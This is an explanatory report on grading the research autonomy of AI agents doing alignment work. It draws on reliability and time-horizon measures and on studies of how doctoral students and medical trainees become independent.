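# Grading the research autonomy of AI systems that do alignment work

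## What is graded, and why it matters for alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. A project might train a chatbot to stop telling users what they want to hear, build a test that catches a model lying, or study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The AI company Anthropic has already given that last problem to AI agents. Until recently, people did every step of such work, but the leading AI companies now give a growing share of it to research agents. A research agent is an AI model with tools (code, computers, search) that carries out research steps by acting, reading the result, and acting again. Grading the agent means judging how much of the research it can do alone, on a five-level scale from reporting raw results to proposing directions across several projects.

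Part of the plan for making AI safe now depends on how well agents do alignment research. OpenAI says it already has an automated "research intern", and its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives help with alignment as one reason for building automated researchers. It also concedes that nobody can assume safety work will keep pace with the models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that as researchers take less part in the work, a company finds it harder to identify, understand and prevent the harms its systems pose. That report is about research that makes AI more capable. The problem is arguably worse in alignment research, because a laboratory uses the results to decide whether to trust a model. Somebody will probably notice if a supposedly faster training method is no faster, but a false finding that a model has stopped deceiving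 people can go unnoticed for a long time while the laboratory uses it to justify releasing the model.

### A research agent's working day

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether a training method makes a model more honest. The agent reads earlier papers and the team's code, writes a script for the experiment, and starts the run. It watches for crashes and fixes what breaks. When the run ends, it counts and plots the results, then writes a summary. The researcher may check every step or read only the summary, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

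Toner and colleagues sort such tasks by the two jobs that drive research at most leading AI companies. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and look for bugs. So far, agents have mostly done the engineers' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, Anthropic's model, with little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

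OpenAI sorted its agents' output by six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. In January 2026 most of the output was code. By August the agents were also monitoring runs and troubleshooting technical problems far more, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output. OpenAI's follow-up in November put the agents' average running time in October at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The article cautions that running time measures activity and is little guide to quality.

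### Capability, autonomy, reliability and task length

People use four different properties as if they were one when they say that an agent is "good at research".

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, whether or not anyone allows or trusts it to work alone. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is an impressive capability, but the task involves almost no autonomy in the sense that matters for grading, because people had fixed both the goal and the measure of success before the model started. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain where Claude has to choose goals.

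Research autonomy is how much of the deciding and checking in a piece of research the agent does acceptably without human help. A well-known definition leaves out the requirement that the work be acceptable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which they can choose separately from its capability. On this definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, and a mediocre one that works through simple, well-scoped tasks unattended has high autonomy. Autonomy in this sense is a permission, and a laboratory can give it to an agent that uses it badly. An agent that runs alone for a week and returns conclusions nobody can use has a lot of permission but very little research autonomy. Presumably, some agents that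 must always ask could also decide more than they have been allowed to.

Success rates don't show how much human help an agent had. OpenAI found that, over a six-month period, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one intervention, meaning a human act during the task that corrects, redirects or rescues the agent. These tasks fairly count as successes, even though a person made some of the decisions.

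Reliability concerns how dependably an agent performs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, break it into four parts:

- consistency, or getting the same outcome when the same task runs again
- robustness to rephrased instructions and faulty tools
- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, in the narrow sense of limits on how much damage a failure does

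Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate misses all this. It averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of successes when a task is run several times. The score is 1 if every task always turns out the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time and get different scores. If the first succeeds nine times in ten on every task, it scores 0.64. If the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, it scores 1. A manager can learn which tasks to keep away from the second agent, but has to check everything the first one does.

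Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on two standard benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, so an agent can be low in capability but high in at least this part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. Neither benchmark tested research, and stronger models have since overtaken the newest ones in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The distinction between capability and reliability should still apply to newer models, even if the specific results do not.

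Newspapers report task length more than other properties, usually under the name "time horizon". The nonprofit evaluator METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent can work alone for two hours, and that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Nor does it mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another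 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) collects press accounts that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. For its November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). So the current generation can carry out a week of work with a checkable answer and still show poor judgement in designing evaluations, which is part of a METR researcher's job.

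A system that can complete long tasks may not complete them reliably. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for unattended work, but high reliability is very hard to measure. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. No existing task set came close to meeting these requirements.

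AI systems also do better on test tasks than on real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times those Google sees. The exact multiples deserve little weight because they rest on one commentator's own conversion between different measures. Some gap is still to be expected, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, while real work is messier. Automatic checks can also miss serious problems. In an older experiment, METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed a sample of its contributions, they found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

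### Who needs a grade

A laboratory needs to grade an agent's autonomy to decide what work to assign it. It already does something similar with its staff. At Anthropic, a new employee gets a specified task, a more experienced one gets a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior decide which problems deserve work. Agents are harder to grade because their strengths are so uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models). A single grade for the whole agent would mislead whoever assigns the work, so a grade has to name the kind of task it covers. Past success is also an unreliable guide. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help rose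 from 23% to 46%, but the mix of tasks also changed, and The Rundown AI points out that researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

An outside evaluator needs a grade to judge risk but has much less information to base it on. Toner and colleagues say public knowledge of how far AI research has been automated depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, it judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent speed-up, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evaluator wants to know how much of the research proceeds without human decisions, which a pass-or-fail result can misrepresent. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that completes a dangerous task alone with one that fails unless its user clicks "approve". The first looks riskier on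 paper, but they argue that the risks are similar in practice because the second agent needs only one click. They propose that a third party certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change.

AI systems produce more output than anyone can read, so a research manager has to choose what to check. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI ran into the problem publicly in October 2026, when it released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. An alignment manager has to find mistakes that are less clear-cut than a sign error, and a grade is useful to the extent that it helps the manager find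 where they are likely to be. To do that, the grade has to draw on the whole record of the work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems (2026)*, a review of the field, makes the general point that an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task, so measuring only the final result is not enough.

### An example experiment

A hypothetical experiment makes the levels easier to compare. A team has a training method that it hopes will make a model give fewer deceptive answers. It gives a research agent 400 prompts. The agent records the model's responses to them before and after the training, and counts the deceptive answers and the refusals.

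| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 31% (124 of 400) | 12% (48 of 400) |
| Refusals | 4% (16 of 400) | 22% (88 of 400) |

If the agent only reports these figures, a grader can recount the 400 responses. If the agent also picks the next experiment, the grader can ask what an experienced researcher would have picked, but two experienced researchers may well disagree. If the agent also decided to work on deceptive answers this year, the grader would have to compare that choice with projects that nobody ran. The central difficulty in grading research autonomy is that the more an agent decides for itself, the less there is to compare its decisions with. METR's staff could score the models' proposed evaluations only by their own judgement of what is useful. In the update that describes that work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,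 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

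## What studies found about how scientists become independent

Universities have had to judge how much research a person can do alone for as long as they have awarded doctorates for original research. A doctoral student starts by taking courses and following instructions, and should finish able to find a question, answer it and defend the answer. Social scientists have mostly studied this transition through interviews or group discussions with four to a few dozen participants. The education researcher David Feldon and colleagues instead scored students' writing. Interviews are good for learning how people fail to become independent, but they don't show how often it happens, which the scores measure better.

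### Why good students fail at research

Lovitts (2008), in *The Transition to Independent Research*, examined why students who do well in their courses fare so differently when they start doing research. Earlier studies had found that 15–25% of American doctoral students who pass their exams never complete the degree. Lovitts held 14 hour-long focus groups with 55 professors, one group for each of seven departments, from physics to English, at each of two research universities. On average, the participants had been professors for 25 years and had supervised 15 dissertations. Lovitts asked them to describe particular students who had become independent easily and others who had struggled or never managed it.

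Most of the strugglers were not weak students. The professors remembered them as very bright in the conventional sense, often with straight A's in college and in graduate school. One biologist thought that getting an A basically means doing everything one is told to do, which is poor practice for working out what one needs to know when nobody is giving instructions. An engineer added that a course problem is closed. The student knows that there is an answer and that finding it can't take very long, because otherwise nobody would have set the problem. (The professors did call some dropouts simply weak, but these had mostly failed their courses or exams and so never reached independent research.)

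But some good researchers had unremarkable grades. An economist recalled a student who had done "okay" in the coursework but came to the office one day with the idea that a concept from the economist's class could solve a puzzle in international economics. The economist hadn't known about the puzzle, and the specialists in international economics knew little about the concept.

Lovitts sorts these stories using the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory of intelligence. Courses and entrance exams reward analytical intelligence. The professors described practical intelligence mostly as common sense and a habit of working without being prompted. Creative intelligence is the ability to come up with good problems and ideas. On this reading, the struggling students had plenty of analytical intelligence but too little of the other two kinds.

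The science and engineering professors said they admitted only students who had already done some research, yet complained that their students had no idea what research was like. Lovitts infers that doing research before graduate school must be very different from doing it there. A likely reason is that an undergraduate in a laboratory usually works on a question somebody else chose, with somebody nearby to help if the experiment goes wrong.

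These portraits may be unreliable because the professors already knew how each student had turned out, and it is easy to remember a successful person as having always been full of ideas. Lovitts spoke to no students. She had also found in earlier work that professors who supervise many doctorates, as all of these did, think about students differently from those who supervise few. The professors called the ability to find one's own ideas a "very powerful predictor" of later research, but nobody had tested this. The only statistical evidence mentioned was one economics department's study of its own students. The best predictor of dissertation quality in that study was the math score on the graduate entrance exam, and it explained very little of the variation. Lovitts's study is therefore good evidence that grades miss something important, but weaker evidence about what they miss.

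### From doing to deciding

The most concrete sign of trouble was a student's inability to find the next step. A biologist described a student who was really good when told to do A, B and C but hated being asked what might follow A, and who dropped out. Other students knocked on their supervisor's door every week for direction, or said they could not make progress on the dissertation without an hour's conversation. A psychologist remembered a student with outstanding grades and a national fellowship who could not get past practical problems in the laboratory, so other people eventually had to solve them for her.

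The physicists said that students who easily became independent broke their work down, documented it and spotted their own mistakes. Professors in other fields said that such students could tell good ideas from bad ones and picked another question when they got stuck.

These students also asked for a great deal of help. One economist praised a student who tried to talk to every visiting speaker, because she wanted ideas and criticism. How often someone consults a supervisor would therefore be a poor measure of dependence. What the person brings to the conversation seems to matter more. A student who brings an idea and asks what is wrong with it has already made some of the decisions, unlike one who comes to be told what to do next.

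A finished dissertation is also poor evidence that the student made the decisions in it. Professors across the focus groups told Lovitts that most students who never really became independent got their doctorates anyway, because their supervisor took pity on them or they found a less demanding one. A psychologist said of such cases that "in the end you did it for them". An engineer, who called the matter confidential, said that requirements vary drastically between supervisors. These admissions are among the more believable findings in the study because they hardly flatter the professors who made them. OpenAI's success rates have the same problem, since they included tasks that a person had stepped in to rescue.

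### How researchers get stuck

Professors in the sciences and social sciences described many students who struggled with how often research fails. "Most of the time you fail," one engineer said, and a physicist estimated that up to 95% of the time spent on some projects was fruitless. Many students had earned straight A's and had no experience with failure.

Some students avoided making decisions because they were afraid to be wrong. An economist explained that even an ordinary study with data requires a long series of choices, such as how to select the sample and what to do about an odd observation. Some students thought about these choices indefinitely. A psychologist had supervised a clever student who was "really spectacular in the lab" but could not design the perfect experiment. He was never willing to run an imperfect one, and he left the programme.

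The historians described two opposite problems. Some students had a grand idea for a project but did not know which documents they would need or how to get them. Others became absorbed in their documents and never got anything out of them. A supervisor could easily overlook the second problem for months, because the student was always busy and had new material to show.

Students often stall for reasons other than a lack of ability. An engineer told Lovitts about students who were ready to drop out because they were getting nowhere. After a few months of daily contact with an advisor or another helper, they regained their confidence and became fairly good researchers. When students reached the research stage but didn't finish, the professors in Lovitts's study mostly blamed the supervision. Baker, Pifer and Flemion (2013), in an exploratory study of doctoral students in two applied social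 sciences, likewise found structural, interpersonal and individual obstacles to independence, and found that students responded to them in various ways, some more effective than others. This suggests paying at least as much attention to what researchers do after getting stuck as to whether they get stuck.

Several professors also thought that students do duller work on topics they did not choose. One historian resolved never to assign topics after watching a colleague do so and receive "incredibly boring papers." This effect is plausible, but those students might have written dull papers anyway, since students who can't find a topic are the most likely to need one from their supervisor.

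### Too much supervision and too little

Gardner (2008), in *What's too much and what's too little?*, interviewed 40 students, ten in chemistry and ten in history at each of two American state universities, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They were at different stages, and 17 were already working on their dissertations. Gardner asked no questions about the transition to independence, but it came up in all 40 interviews.

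The paper's title comes from a chemist near the end of his doctorate who felt that his supervisor had at times abandoned him. Students usually described the problem in terms of "hand-holding". A historian who had just finished a doctorate said that students who get too much of it never learn to think, and those who get too little fail.

Two of the chemists had supervisors at opposite extremes. Karen's supervisor told her to become more independent, which she wanted too. But whenever she had a different idea about how to do something, he got annoyed, ignored her for months, and then pressed her until she did it his way. She thought he couldn't help it, because the head of a laboratory group has to express his own creativity through the students who do the experiments. Lynn's supervisor never interfered. She liked running her own life, but sometimes she needed to be told what he wanted and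 by when. She said students are there to learn how to do research, "not all of the sudden being able to do it".

Karen's supervisor made it impossible to judge how independent she was, because when a supervisor overrules every idea, the student's work looks the same whether the student had good ideas or none. Lynn's supervisor would presumably have learned more, but he risked learning it only after months of wasted work.

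It is not entirely clear from Gardner's article whether chemists or historians found it harder to become independent. Chemists work in groups, often for 60 or 70 hours a week, and rely heavily on each other, while historians work alone and rely more on their supervisors. Gardner reports that the chemists talked more about the difficulty of becoming independent, and suggests that the change was greater for them. Later, though, she writes that isolation often made the transition even harder for the historians. Both may be true, since the chemists complained mainly about a lack of structure and the historians about a lack of company.

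Gardner recommends giving students independent projects earlier in the degree and agreeing on periodic checkpoints once the dissertation begins. This advice is sensible, but her study could not test it because she did not follow students from one stage to the next or measure the quality of their research. The interviews show that students suffer from both too much and too little supervision, but they do not show how much is best.

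*Cognitive apprenticeship and the supervision of science and engineering research assistants* (Maher, Gilmore and colleagues, 2013) examined a more specific theory of supervision. In a cognitive apprenticeship, an expert makes normally invisible thinking visible to a learner, coaches the learner through the same kind of thinking, and gradually withdraws. Maher and colleagues found abundant evidence of the "cognitive" part but only questionable evidence of the "apprenticeship" part. They concluded that working as a research assistant can build research skills very effectively, but only if both the supervisor and the student deliberately use the work for that purpose.

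### What happened when researchers scored the work

The best evidence on whether students improve comes from Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*. They recruited 336 students who began doctorates in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in 2014. They asked each student to send in a piece of research writing every year for four years, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal, that nobody else had edited. Two raters, working blind, scored each piece on 12 skills, including forming testable hypotheses, using proper controls, analysing data, basing conclusions on results, and naming alternative explanations and limitations. The raters' scores agreed well.

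Feldon and colleagues dropped students with too little data and grouped the remaining 297 by how their scores changed over the four years.

| Course of the scores over four years | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 35% |
| Decline, then improvement | 13% |
| Low and flat | 25% |
| Decline | 26% |

So about half of the students showed no improvement in four years of training designed to make them independent researchers. This result is striking, but it has some problems. The share of scores that were missing rose from 31% in the first year to 57% in the fourth. A statistical test did not detect a pattern in which scores were missing, but that is not very reassuring with so many gaps. The students also submitted different kinds of documents, so someone who wrote a polished proposal one year and a rough draft the next might seem to have got worse. Finally, the scores measure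 written scientific argument. Feldon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure laboratory skills, and none of the 12 skills they did measure is choosing between projects.

They also sorted the students into high, medium and low groups within each year and counted how many moved up or stayed at the top. From the first year to the second, 37% did, compared with 24% from the second to the third and only 7% from the third to the fourth. But the high group's average rose by about half a point over the study, on a scale of roughly three points, while the low group's rose by only a tenth of a point. A student could therefore fall out of the high group without writing any worse than before.

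Students were much more likely to improve steadily if they reported in their second year that postdocs, researchers who have a doctorate but not yet a permanent post, took part in laboratory discussions. Active senior students made a similar difference to improvement between the last two years measured. Neither the actions of the head of the laboratory nor the mere presence of postdocs had a detectable effect.

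Feldon and colleagues say that students were over four times as likely to improve steadily in laboratories where postdocs joined the discussion, which overstates the effect. The figure of 4.2 is an odds ratio. If a quarter of students in other laboratories improved steadily, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that about 58% did in laboratories with such postdocs, a little over twice the share. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 11.1. Students were not assigned to laboratories at random, so the laboratories where postdocs join the discussion may well be better in other ways.

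These results seem to contradict Lovitts's professors, who named the supervisor as the most important influence in a student's surroundings. But the professors were talking about themselves and their colleagues, and mainly about who finishes the degree. A supervisor can help a student finish without improving the student's skills. The study also does not settle Gardner's question about the right amount of guidance, because Feldon and colleagues did not ask how much the supervisor let the student decide. They asked which laboratory members took part in each activity and how well students got on with the faculty.

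### Do the skills arrive in order?

Grading researchers by levels is simpler if researchers gain skills in a fixed order, because a person who has reached one level can then be assumed to have the skills of the levels before it. The natural guess is that people first learn to carry out experiments, then to interpret them, and then to think up new ones.

Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues (2013), in *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, found a different order when they scored graduate students' research proposals. Students seemed to learn to place a study in the context of earlier literature and form testable hypotheses before they learned to analyse data and draw conclusions from it. If this is right, a student can be good at proposing hypotheses but still bad at interpreting results. The order may partly reflect the use of proposals, which give students more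 room to discuss the literature than to interpret results. The finding also does not show that good judgement about what to study comes early, because a testable hypothesis may not be worth testing.

The later and larger study by Feldon and colleagues does not fit easily with any strict order. They looked for groups of students with similar scores and found groups that differed mostly in overall level. The high group was relatively good at all 12 skills, and the low group was relatively bad at all of them. No sizeable group had, say, excellent hypotheses and poor conclusions. This method could miss a modest order within each group, but the results suggest that in people the skills largely rise and fall together.

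Another possibility is that research skill comes in jumps. Education researchers use the term "threshold concept" for an idea that, once grasped, changes how a learner sees the whole subject. Kiley and Wisker (2009), in *Threshold concepts in research education and evidence of threshold crossing*, asked 65 experienced supervisors which thresholds research students have to cross and how to tell when they have crossed them. Similarly, an engineer in Lovitts's study warned new students that nothing would make sense for a long time, and that the pieces would then come together fairly quickly, after which they would know a good research move from a bad one.

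This is how it looks to supervisors, but there is still little evidence from measured performance. *Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge tracing* uses scored writing by biology students to test whether performance on one skill predicts gains in others. It notes that earlier studies had few participants and did not make clear which skills depend on which thresholds. For now, it is safest to assume that a high score on one research skill makes the other skills more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

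### After the doctorate

Becoming independent often takes longer than the degree. Laudel and Gläser (2008), in *From apprentice to colleague*, argue that a scientist has three careers at once: a chain of research problems, each building on the last; a position in the scientific community, which moves from apprentice to colleague; and a series of jobs. These careers can advance at different rates, for instance when someone has a lectureship but no research programme yet, and they found that this prolongs the transition to independence.

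In a pilot study of early-career researchers in Australia, Laudel and Gläser found that a successful PhD and a period of intensive research before the first normal academic job helped researchers most in becoming independent. Lack of time for research was the greatest hindrance. They concluded that the move to independence now takes place largely between the doctorate and the first academic post. However, they reused interviews from another project, which left gaps in the data. That project had concentrated on staff who both teach and do research, and there might have been fewer complaints about time if the sample had included more full-time researchers.

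Laudel (2017), in *How do National Career Systems Promote or Hinder the Emergence of New Research Lines?*, compared case studies from Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. Scientific communities expect early-career researchers to develop their own lines of research, but the conditions for doing so differ between national career systems. One researcher could therefore look more independent than an equally able one because their system leaves more room to start a new line. In *The experiences of research fellows seeking independence in multiple communities of practice*, Petichakis, Saetnan and Clark (2019) identified three themes from interviews with research fellows: freedom to explore, managing relationships, and luck. It would be unwise to generalise much from these interviews because they covered only four people, all with prestigious fellowships at one British university.

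The most recent study covered only six people, Yusuke Sakurai of Hiroshima University and five colleagues, all education researchers, who studied themselves. They drew their careers as rivers, with bends, rapids and calm stretches, and interviewed each other about the drawings. According to Asia Research News' *Why researcher independence doesn't start or end with a PhD* (2026), they found that independence grows in a "bumpy" way, with setbacks and no clear point at which a person becomes independent. Conferences, job searches, rejections and invitations to review other people's work all played a part. Their sense of being independent also depended on recognition from others. According to the study, even experienced researchers may not feel independent if they can't choose their projects.

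The six participants were education researchers, who are not typical scientists, and asking them to draw their careers as rivers probably led them to describe twists and turns. Still, the uneven progress they described fits the scores that Feldon and colleagues collected, in which only about a third of students improved steadily. A job offer or an invitation to review shows that other people trust a researcher's judgement, perhaps with good reason. But a researcher without a permanent job may have excellent judgement and no permission to use it. Sakurai and colleagues describe what it takes to be and feel independent in a university, which includes permission as well as ability.

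### Markers worth looking for

This evidence can suggest what to look for in a researcher's work, but none of it is strong enough to set a pass mark. Whether the same things are worth looking for in an AI's work is a separate question.

| Finding | Strength of evidence | Marker or failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent course-takers can fail at research | Moderate: a recurring theme among 55 professors, but from memory (Lovitts) | Marker: makes progress on a problem with no known answer |
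| Students who struggle often cannot find the next step | Moderate: examples from several fields in the same focus groups | Marker: brings a proposal and asks for criticism. Failure: returns for instructions after each step |
| Finished work can hide a supervisor's decisions | Moderate: professors admitted it about their own practice (Lovitts) | Marker: the log shows that the researcher made the main decisions |
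| Repeated failure and fear of error bring work to a halt | Weak to moderate: individual cases that professors recalled | Marker: changes the method or question after a failure. Failure: endless planning, or endless data with no conclusion |
| Both close control and neglect do harm | Weak to moderate: 40 student interviews with no measure of research quality (Gardner) | Marker: disagrees with the supervisor and gives reasons. Failure: drifts when nobody sets a deadline |
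| About half of students do not improve over four years | Moderate: blind scores for 297 students, with many missing (Feldon and colleagues) | Failure: repeats the same mistakes despite more experience |
| Students improve more where senior colleagues join discussions | Weak to moderate: measured performance, but no random assignment and wide margins of error (Feldon and colleagues) | Marker: later work shows the effect of earlier criticism |
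| Hypotheses may come before sound conclusions | Weak: scored proposals point this way (Timmerman and colleagues), but the larger study found that skills mostly vary together | Failure: good hypotheses followed by conclusions that the data do not support |
| Established independence shows in a new line of research | Weak to moderate: case studies in three countries (Laudel) | Marker: starts a connected series of questions that the supervisor did not supply |
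| Independence develops unevenly and depends partly on recognition | Weak: six researchers studying their own careers (Sakurai and colleagues) | Marker: good judgement persists across projects and after setbacks. Failure: has a reputation that recent work does not support |

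## Scales already used to judge independence in people

Teachers, hospitals and appointment committees all have to decide how much to leave to a person, but their scales measure different things. A teacher can grade how much guidance a student gets, a hospital can grade how much supervision a trainee doctor still needs, and a committee can grade how far a scientist's publications have moved away from their former supervisor's.

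### Guidance: the Research Skill Development framework

John Willison and Kerry O'Regan of the University of Adelaide drew up the Research Skill Development framework in 2006 and published it in a journal article in 2007. Teachers use it to plan and mark research tasks for students from primary school to doctoral level. It is a grid whose five columns are degrees of autonomy and whose six rows are facets of research: starting an inquiry, finding or generating data, evaluating the data and the process, organising, analysing, and communicating.

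The row on finding and generating data in the 2012 version of the University of Adelaide's *Research Skill Development Framework* shows how the grid works. The last column adds a hypothetical study of whether cold slows seed germination.

| Degree of autonomy | What the student does | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prescribed | Uses a set method on a set source in which the data are obvious | Counts the sprouted seeds in two labelled trays every day |
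| 2. Bounded | Uses a set method on set sources in which the data are not obvious | Uses the same trays, but has to work out which seeds count as sprouted |
| 3. Scaffolded | Chooses the sources and one of several set methods | Chooses the species and one of three methods on the teacher's list |
| 4. Student-initiated | Decides what data to collect and chooses a method within guidelines | Decides what to measure and picks a method that meets the teacher's rules on sample size |
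| 5. Open | Decides what data to collect and chooses or devises a method without outside guidelines | Designs the whole experiment, including how many seeds are enough |

The largest step is from the third degree to the fourth. Willison (2010), in *Development Of All Students' Research Skill Becomes A Knowledge Society*, calls the first three degrees "closed inquiry" because the teacher sets the question, the procedures and the form of the answer. At the fourth degree students set these themselves with some guidance, and at the fifth they set them with only the standards of the discipline to guide them. Even at the lower degrees of the grid, though, students ask questions that come up while they analyse their data, so they practise asking good follow-up questions in someone else's project before they start a project from their own question.

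A student can have a high degree of autonomy, directing an entire project, and still do the work only just well enough to pass. Willison, Sabir and Thomas (2017), in *Shifting dimensions of autonomy in students' research and employment*, compare this to Olympic diving, where judges score both the difficulty of a dive and how well the diver performs it.

The degree can also go down. A first-year human biology course at Adelaide moves its students from the second degree to the fourth within a year, but second-year students usually start at the second degree again because the material is harder. Willison and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with seven business students near the end of a master's degree. One had worked at the fifth degree at a phone company, studying how customers came and went when competitors switched on new equipment, but worked at the second after he changed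 jobs. Another worked at the fifth degree in his job but possibly at a lower one in his academic research at the same time. Seven people's recollections are weak evidence about students in general, but they show that one person can work at different degrees in different settings.

Most of the evidence that the framework works is about teaching. In the human biology course, students do a literature task in the first semester and field research at the end of the second. Willison (2009) reports that the correlation between the two marks rose from 0.2, before teachers based their marking on the framework, to 0.57 in 2007, after they had used it for about three years. This means the earlier mark went from predicting 4% of the variation in the later one to predicting about a third. Willison attributes the rise to students carrying skills over from one task to the other. But teachers had also started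 to mark both tasks on the same six facets, which could make the marks more alike even if students had learned nothing extra.

In most disciplines, students improved by an average of one degree per semester. At that rate they would go from the bottom of the scale to the top in two years, which is believable only if the degrees are relative to what each course demands. Willison warns of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the same framework shaped both the marking and the questionnaires, so he also interviewed students a year after their courses. *When academics integrate research skill development in the curriculum* (Willison, 2012) covers 28 courses at five universities and 46 of these interviews. Willison concludes that the skills were useful in later study and especially in jobs.

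Questionnaires and interviews can't show whether two teachers would independently place the same student at the same degree of independence. In the study of business students, four researchers usually agreed completely, but only after arguing over each transcript.

### Supervision: entrustment in medical training

Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a named task under a stated amount of supervision. In 2005, the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organising these decisions around "entrustable professional activities". These are units of work, such as caring for a healthy newborn, that a hospital can hand over to a trainee who has shown enough competence. *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016) gives five levels of supervision.

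| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch, and gradually start to do parts of the task | Leads the task |
| 2 | Do the whole task under direct supervision | Stays in the room, ready to take over |
| 3 | Do the whole task under indirect supervision | Stays available within minutes; checks all findings at first, then only the key ones, then none |
| 4 | Do the whole task unsupervised | Hears a report the same day or the next |
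| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Leaves their supervision to the trainee |

Level 3 covers a wide range, and some users have divided it. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a scheme for radiation technologists in Taiwan that has separate sub-levels for checking everything, checking key items, and checking key items only if needed. The same number can also mean different things in different schemes, so a level means little without its definition. In the 15 American programmes covered by *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* (2026), a trainee at level 4 may still need to discuss complex cases with a supervisor, and only level 5 means working without supervision.

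Supervisors give trainees a separate level for each task because readiness to work unsupervised can differ between tasks. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (2020) found that about 98% of American paediatricians had reached the level for unsupervised practice in newborn care by the end of their training, but only 53% had done so in behavioural and mental health.

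The question that supervisors answer has also changed. *Scales, numbers, and words to support entrustment decisions about trainees* (Burch, de Graaf and colleagues, 2024) explains that earlier scales focused on how much help a trainee needed with an activity, while supervisors use newer ones to recommend a level of supervision for future activities. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, for instance, supervisors said how far they would trust a student at the next patient encounter. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it requires supervisors to predict as well as observe.

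### What sways supervisors

Supervisors consider more than skill when a patient's safety is at stake. *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (2024) notes that they generally weigh more factors when entrusting a task to a trainee than when only assessing one. Some of these extra factors are justified. Ten Cate and colleagues treat honesty, reliability and a willingness to ask for help as no less fundamental than competence, because a supervisor who has left the room depends on the trainee to report problems.

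Other influences have little to do with the trainee. Ten Cate and colleagues list the supervisor's general readiness to rely on people, earlier bad experiences with trainees, how long the supervisor and trainee have known each other, the time of day, and competing work on a busy ward. Sometimes a trainee gets a task because somebody has to do it. The list comes from published studies and a two-day meeting of experts, and it doesn't show how large each influence is.

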